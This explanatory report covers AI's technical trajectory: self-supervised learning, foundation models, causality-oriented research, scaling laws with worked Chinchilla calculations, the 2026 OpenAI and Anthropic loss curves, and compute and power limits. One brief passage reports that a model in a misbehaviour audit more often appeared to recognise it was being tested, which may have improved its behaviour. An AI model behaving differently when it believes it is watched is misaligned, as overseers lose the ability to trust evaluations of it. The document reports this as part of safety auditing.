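# The expected technical direction of AI over the next five to ten years: scale, self-training, foundation models, distribution shift and causality

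## Which technical directions are in contention, and who proposed them?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots, image generators and coding agents, use deep learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers disagree about what will drive progress over the next five to ten years. Some expect larger training runs to keep producing better systems. Others expect progress from models that learn from unlabelled data and their own attempts, single general models that people adapt to new tasks with a few examples, or methods that learn cause and effect and so keep working in unfamiliar conditions. Another group wants to combine learning with explicit knowledge and rules of reasoning, the main concerns of earlier AI. These proposals took roughly their present form in a handful of talks, essays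 and papers between 2019 and 2021.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the layer above. The weights are the network's parameters, and training means adjusting them. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Programmers don't specify what each layer responds to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and whose deeper layers might come to detect faces.

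*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "I like ___ sprouts". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. If "Brussels" gets 0.25, the loss on this gap is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. An algorithm calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. If "Brussels" then gets 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls from 4 to 2. A perplexity of 4 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers care about the average loss on text the network has not seen, because a network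 can memorise the text it has seen.

In self-supervised learning, software hides part of a text and the model learns to predict it, so nobody has to label the data. Google's BERT (2018) learned by filling gaps, while the GPT models learn to predict the next token, such as "sprouts" after "I like Brussels". Pretraining means doing this over an enormous body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained on about 10 trillion words of text using about 25,000 specialised chips for about 100 days, equivalent to nearly 7,000 years on a single chip.

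A pretrained model can finish sentences. To get it to sort reviews into happy and unhappy ones, a restaurant chain can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of reviews that people have labelled. The chain can also leave the parameters alone and put a few labelled reviews in the prompt, and the model may pick up the task from those (in-context learning). In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and training adjusts its parameters using a reward for success. For example, developers can ask how many sprouts to buy for six guests who eat eight each, have the model write a hundred solutions, and reward the ones that end in 48. They can also train the model on the text of the successful solutions, which is one form of self-training.

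The training distribution is the mix of data that the training examples came from. If a model was trained on modern recipes and restaurant reviews, a seventeenth-century cookbook lies some way outside that distribution, and using the model on the cookbook involves a distribution shift.

### The 2021 Turing lecture

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Their prize lecture, printed in July 2021 as *Deep Learning for AI*, set out much of the agenda that researchers still argue over. They granted that scaling up often improves a system dramatically, as when GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, which had only 1.5 billion parameters. But they also saw "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone".

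They found these by comparing machines with people. Machines needed far too many labelled examples, or far too many trials in reinforcement learning. They coped badly when test data differed from training data, so their performance tended to drop between the laboratory and the field. They did best at perception and other tasks that people do without effort, while work on tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy".

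The lecture proposed self-supervised learning as a remedy for the shortage of labels and supported it with an argument from information theory. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂ N bits on average. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, that is about ten bits per picture. A reward also carries only a few bits. Audio and video carry vastly more, and self-supervised learning can make use of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since it counts all bits alike and many of the bits in a video describe things like rustling leaves. Bengio and his co-authors recognized that video was harder than text. A network can list a probability for every possible next word, but the plausible continuations of a video clip are too many and too complex to list this way. They called representing them properly "essentially an unsolved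 problem".

### Foundation models

Work on text was going much better, and in August 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford (Bommasani and colleagues) named the resulting systems foundation models. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They acknowledged that the ingredients were old. Transfer learning, or reusing what a model learned on one task for another, made such models possible, and scale made them powerful. Scale required better chips, much more data, and the transformer, a 2017 network design whose "attention" mechanism lets each token draw on whichever other tokens are relevant to it.

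They chose the name "foundation model" because such a model is incomplete until it is adapted, and a bad one endangers everything built on it. They considered "language model" too narrow, because the same approach was spreading to images, speech and protein sequences, and "general-purpose model" didn't convey the need for adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless uses "general-purpose AI" for much the same class of system. By 2021 almost every leading language system was an adaptation of one of a few models, such as BERT, so an improvement or a flaw in one of them could affect the whole field at once.

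The most striking evidence was in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt, which nobody had trained it to do or anticipated. If one unplanned ability could appear with scale, others might too, including those the Turing lecture found missing, though the Stanford group did not go that far. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What’s Next in Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Christopher Manning, a member of the group, said the decade's most important research might appear in areas including foundation models, models that learn by acting in a physical or simulated world, and AI whose decisions people can interpret. He also said that building a model from mountains of digital data "is not sufficient".

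### Bengio's "System 2" programme

Bengio had been working on the other two deficiencies together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. In his December 2019 NeurIPS keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) assigned the deep learning of the day to System 1 and argued that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would not be enough to get further. His argument starts with distribution shift and leads to causality.

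Standard learning theory assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and it gives no guarantees when they don't. Bengio's replacement for this assumption starts from the observation that actions are local in space and time. A change in the world therefore usually comes from an intervention on a few causes and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If a model stores its knowledge in separate pieces that match those mechanisms, a change makes only one or two pieces out of date, and the model can relearn them from a few new examples. Knowledge isn't separated this way in a model that has only recorded which things occur together, so one change can make a large part of it out of date.

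Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, illustrate the difference with two equations. E = mc² should hold whatever else changes. "This year's GDP is 1.05 times last year's, plus noise" may fit one country's records very well but fail when that country's circumstances change.

Reasoning is one of the directions in contention because people handle new situations by recombining old knowledge. Someone who knows what happens to a dropped ball can say what would happen to a dropped phone, or to a dropped "zog", without having seen either fall. Bengio (2021) gives this example in a lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, which also describes a network divided into specialist modules that communicated through a small shared workspace. In a simulated maze of four rooms, it found the goal in 96% of unseen layouts, against 62%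 for a standard network with memory. This was a very small problem, and Goyal and Bengio wrote that how to combine such ideas efficiently in a single system was still an open question.

Bengio also urged researchers to build test sets that reflect the changes a system will face in use, which would not require a new kind of network, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021). Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which guarantees that the two sets have the same distribution.

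### Build it in, or let computation find it?

An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some solutions over others before it sees any data. Every learner needs one, since many different rules fit any finite set of examples. Goyal and Bengio thought that more data and compute were important but insufficient without further biases of the System 2 kind. They conceded that built-in structure is a sort of "training data in disguise", and that its advantage may shrink when the real dataset is very large. They expected this advantage to show mainly where a system has only a few examples of a new situation.

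Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI history that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. He reasoned that the available computation looks fixed over a single research project, so adding human knowledge seems the obvious way to improve a system. This works at first, but as computation gets much cheaper, the hand-built knowledge gets in the way and a simpler method overtakes the system. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

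Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" never mentions language models, though people often cite it in support of making them larger. Sutton thought two methods, search and learning, would scale without limit, and his praise of self-play supports having models practise on problems at least as much as it supports bigger pretraining runs. He chose his examples after the results were known, which weakens his argument. The successful methods also had some built-in structure. By his own account, modern vision networks still use convolution, a rule that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image.

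The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied directly within a year. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) objected that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended, so success at them is little evidence of progress on common sense, which is open-ended. An older experiment of his shows what learning from examples can miss. He trained a simple kind of neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, such as 0010 and 1010. When given 1111, the network answers 1110, where a person would answer 1111. The last digit was zero in every training example, and what the network learned about the other digits doesn't carry over to it.

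The network's answer fits its training data, since the rule "copy the first three digits and write a zero" works for every training example. The network lacks the human preference for a rule that treats all digits alike, so the experiment makes a good case for inductive bias but a weaker one against learning in general. Marcus's other evidence is more dated. He reported that when GPT-2 was given a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it put the total at seventeen. By the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems answered PhD-level science questions as well as specialists did, though they still failed at some basic tasks.

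Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, a large store of partly causal knowledge, and an internal model of where people and things are, which the system updates as events unfold. Without something like this, he wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2". He was sympathetic to Bengio's programme but thought it too mild. Bengio wanted many of the same abilities, such as handling variables and recombining small pieces of knowledge, but he wanted networks to learn them, because hand-written symbols cope poorly with uncertainty and with learning at scale.

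### What it would mean for one direction to dominate

None of these directions excludes the others. GPT-3 was large, self-supervised and a foundation model. Every transformer uses attention, which Bengio called the core ingredient of System 2 reasoning. Sutton allowed that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but complained that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other. Proponents of these directions disagree mainly about whether abilities such as causal reasoning will emerge from general training or researchers will have to design for them.

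A forecast that one direction will "dominate" may mean that it will take most of the money and compute, cause most of the gains in capability, or be present in most of the systems people use. A direction can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The transformer came from a single paper and now underlies most leading general-purpose systems, so a small share of spending can have very large effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, since January 2025, improvements had come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from increasing model size alone. Pretraining was contributing a smaller share of new gains, but the systems that improved still depended on it.

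"Scaling" can also mean more than one thing. Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (November 2026) that, according to Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, scaling is hitting limits. If that refers to bigger pretraining runs, it doesn't contradict Sutton's argument, which covers any general method that turns more computation into better results, including search and practice.

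## Do larger training runs still produce better models?

Researchers can measure the effect of scaling in the narrower sense, bigger pretraining runs, because a language model's loss falls very regularly as the run grows. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of trained models, that relates the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute. Developers fit one to small, cheap runs and use it to estimate the loss of an expensive run. For years after GPT-4, outsiders couldn't check whether the leading companies' models were still improving on this measure, because the companies kept their models' losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs in the last weeks of 2026.

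### The 2020 power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that turn tokens into lists of numbers), and N_c is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The loss followed the same form of curve for data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

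With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. By their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

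### Chinchilla

Two years later DeepMind reached a different answer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that treats size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can always be certain which word comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

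The training compute C, in FLOP, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters (N) on 1.4 trillion tokens (D) takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. The loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which is a perplexity of 6.9.

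With 100 times the compute, 6ND = 5.9 × 10²⁵. Since C depends on N times D, a 1% increase in either N or D takes the same extra compute. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by α% of its value, and raising D by 1% lowers the data term by β% of its value. These two gains are equal at the best split, so α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β). Solving the two equations gives about 260 billion parameters and 38 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.053, the data term to 0.065 and the loss to 1.81, a perplexity of 6.1.

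A hundredfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.13, from 1.94 to 1.81. No model can get below 1.69, so the reducible part falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. With these constants, the reducible loss along the best path shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what is left. The formula has no point at which more compute stops helping, but each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much. If one run costs $1 million, a run with half the reducible loss costs about $90 million at the same price per operation, and a run with a quarter of it costs about $8 billion.

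Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing model size and training data at about the same rate, which works out to around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the example, with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

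The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* report that Henighan and colleagues found that the power-law relationships seen in text models also hold for models that generate images, video and solutions to mathematical problems. The notes also report that returns shrink predictably when a run repeats its data, so D in the formula is best read as the number of fresh tokens.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers normally lower it as a run nears its end. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for every model and judged shorter runs by loss readings taken partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule does worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same amount of text, so these readings made short runs look worse than they were. This favoured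 putting extra compute into larger models.

Later work found that this was at most part of the explanation. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), pointed to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count. These make up a large share of a very small model, so omitting them distorts the trend. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla formula at the small model sizes used in 2020, with the same omission, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's. Tomer Porian and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiments for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and closed the gap by counting the computation in the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training and tuning the optimiser for each model size. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

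The Chinchilla fit had faults too. For *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, recovered the data points from one of the Chinchilla paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants didn't fit the points well. Error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding the exponents to two digits made the fit worse. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Working through the example above with both sets of constants shows how much the result depends on them.

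| Constants | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 260 billion | 38 trillion | 0.053 | 0.065 | 1.81 |
| Refitted | 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Refitted | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 770 billion | 13 trillion | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1.89 |

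The two versions give nearly the same result for Chinchilla, which lies close to the data, but model sizes that differ threefold for the larger budget. Their predicted losses differ much less, because near the best split between model size and data, trading some size for data hardly changes the loss. With the refitted constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Both versions show diminishing returns, but neither is reliable for choosing the exact split for a run far larger than the ones used in the fit. The constants are also specific to one company's text, tokenizer and training methods, so 1.69 and 1.82 are not estimates of a universal randomness in language.

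Developers now often ignore the 20-to-1 rule on purpose, because it minimises only the cost of training, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note, says that a bigger model with more compute gets better "at some level", but that this is harder to achieve in practice. OpenAI's recent history seems to support this.

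### The loss curves of late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki wanted companies to compare losses and use them in shared safety standards.

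OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because code is more repetitive than ordinary prose. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on both companies' figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The drop from 0.99 to 0.761 means the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%.

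Most of the improvement came at the end. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published points, leaving out the unreleased model. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss in that fit fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With other ways of fitting the trend, estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news article on METR's work.

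Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own curve, by Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on public release, reached 0.237. An internal model from November reached 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A Claude loss of 0.25 and a GPT loss of 0.76 don't mean that the Claude model predicts three times as well.

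Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Based on 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and February 2025, by 0.025 a year from then until April 2026, and by 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. The last rate covers only seven months, and about half of that fall comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve had been rather flat before.

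### Has pretraining sped up?

Whatever the bend means, the curves are hard to reconcile with the view, common in 2024 and 2025, that pretraining had stopped producing gains. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining was still improving while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. The stronger claim, that pretraining progress has become several times faster, faces three objections, some more serious than others.

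The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubted it. Small samples produce noise, but every model was tested on the same text, so a hard passage is hard for all of them and largely cancels out of the comparison. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain a steady fall across several models. A more serious concern is that the text is all code from one company. If OpenAI put more code into its recent training mixtures, or more code in its own style, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on text in general. Testing the models on a broader set of texts would settle whether this happened.

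Another concerns tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token passage is 900, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well averages about 0.95. That increase is more than twice the yearly fall that METR measured before 2026. If uncorrected, the change of tokenizer could have hidden real progress around 2024 and made the early line too flat, which would inflate the factor of seven. It couldn't have produced the drop after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

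The strongest objection is that OpenAI was catching up after its own delays. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the previous two years. Once the problems were solved, the company could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power it had already built up. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for further scale-ups. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

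The flat stretch fits this account. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 came out over about a year with losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, as one would expect if they shared a base model or used very similar ones. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a loss of 0.876. So the loss fell when OpenAI trained a larger model, and the line otherwise stayed flat because most of the company's releases did not have larger base models.

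If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good guide to the future, and the average over the whole period is better. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the early rate and a quarter of the late one. Anthropic had no comparable flat stretch to make up for, and its loss fell only moderately faster in 2026, which supports this middle position. Two more years of data from both companies would show whether the faster decline came from a backlog, which would run out, or from a lasting acceleration.

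The companies' graphs of loss against date also can't show how much of the fall came from larger runs, because the training method kept changing. The scaling experiments show that a larger run lowers the loss when the method stays the same. Raschka wanted the companies' loss plotted against training compute instead, but neither company has published that graph. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The hundredfold run in the worked example, at 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would also fall below that figure.

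### Loss and capability scores

A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model more capable. Loss and capability have improved together over the long run, but they have diverged for periods of a year or more. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the figures below use Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small gaps between the companies' scores mean little.

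| Model | Loss on its developer's test text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

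o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also improved without a lower loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that reasoning models built on base models of equal loss gained ECI points 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). He wasn't sure that the figure would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

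Changes in loss and in benchmark scores also came at different times. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on 5 December 2026 in a note, summarised by Techkoll, that had less review than METR's full reports. Their explanation is that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens, for instance by working through a problem before answering. A base model's loss measures only the first, while ECI and METR's index depend on both because their tests let a model write at length.

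On this account, OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly in their use of long outputs, with the loss nearly flat, and the 2026 models improved more through the loss. Total progress could then have stayed steady, but only if one source of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. If the account is right, tests that don't let models write out their reasoning should show a break in the trend in 2026 even if ECI doesn't. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reported that its models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning as the loss falls, which gives this prediction some support. Another possibility is that a fall of 0.1 in loss may not add the same number of ECI points at every level, because ECI's units come from a statistical model of benchmark results.

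Trends also differ by company. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observed that the ECI acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. An apparent change in the pace of the whole field may therefore be one company adopting what another already does.

A larger base model may bring benefits that capability scores don't measure. Anthropic audited four models that had gone through its later training stages together, and the misbehaviour score fell with each step up in size, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed signs of knowing it was being tested more often than the other models did, which could have improved its behaviour.

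### Why the loss doesn't reveal which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. In a 1,000-token text, one token might be the answer to a hard calculation. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, the loss on it falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. A model that only got slightly better at guessing indentation and variable names could show the same drop. Even a forecast of the loss that is accurate to two decimal places is therefore compatible with very different sets of skills.

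Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97%, 54% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can look like a sudden new ability to anyone who tests only the whole task. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this case in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, an apparent jump in arithmetic ability became a gradual improvement. Their result makes abilities more predictable in principle, if a forecaster knows which steps a task requires and how accuracy on each one varies with the loss. Nobody has that information in advance for a task like finding a new proof.

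So far people have matched abilities to losses after the fact. Pachocki observed that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. Pachocki also forecast that further transformative capabilities should come between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November 2026. The company would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at METR's recent rate, or in autumn 2027 at the slower average rate since GPT-4.

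## Can chips, power and money keep growing through 2030 and beyond?

Each further cut in a model's loss takes many times more compute, so larger training runs can drive progress only as long as developers can build, power and pay for them. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a developer may already have done a larger run.

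### What fourfold growth adds up to

Developers can raise training compute with more chips, faster chips or longer runs, and the three gains multiply. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that runs were getting 20% longer each year and assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these gains would multiply compute by about 1.73 each year (1.2 × 1.44). For compute to grow fourfold each year, developers would also need about 2.3 times as many chips each year (4/1.73).

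Longer training runs can't contribute much more to growth in compute. If a company trains one model for too long, a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and still overtake it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. If they stay that length, the number of chips has to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

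If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase about a thousandfold in five years (4⁵ = 1,024) and about a millionfold in ten. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's compute, that would be roughly 10³⁰ FLOP in 2031 and 10³³ in 2036. Power and cost grow more slowly because chips improve. In the 2025 report's projections, power for the largest runs grows 2.1-fold a year and reaches about 10 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. The price of the largest clusters grows 1.9-fold a year, to about $200 billion.

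If those rates continued for five more years, a single training run would need about 400 GW and a single cluster would cost about $5 trillion. For comparison, the United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023. Companies are already building towards the 2030 figures, extreme as they are, but reaching the 2035 figures would require an economy and a power system very different from today's.

### Four limits on a run in 2030

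At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold growth each year for six years would bring that to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI worked out whether power, chip manufacturing, data and latency would each allow a run of that size.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Including cooling, networking and other overheads, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which would spread the work out. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24,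 so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. The threefold saving from longer runs now looks doubtful. Without it, the run would need about 17 gigawatts.

Northern Virginia, the largest US data-centre hub, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centres. Epoch AI thought a single campus could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so a developer would probably have to spread the training run over several sites. It projected that all US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 GW and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single run, the run would have about 8 GW.

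Developers could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimates that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, so anyone who could afford the chips could also afford the power. Time is a bigger problem than cost. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a transmission line takes about ten years, and the average wait for a grid connection had reached five years.

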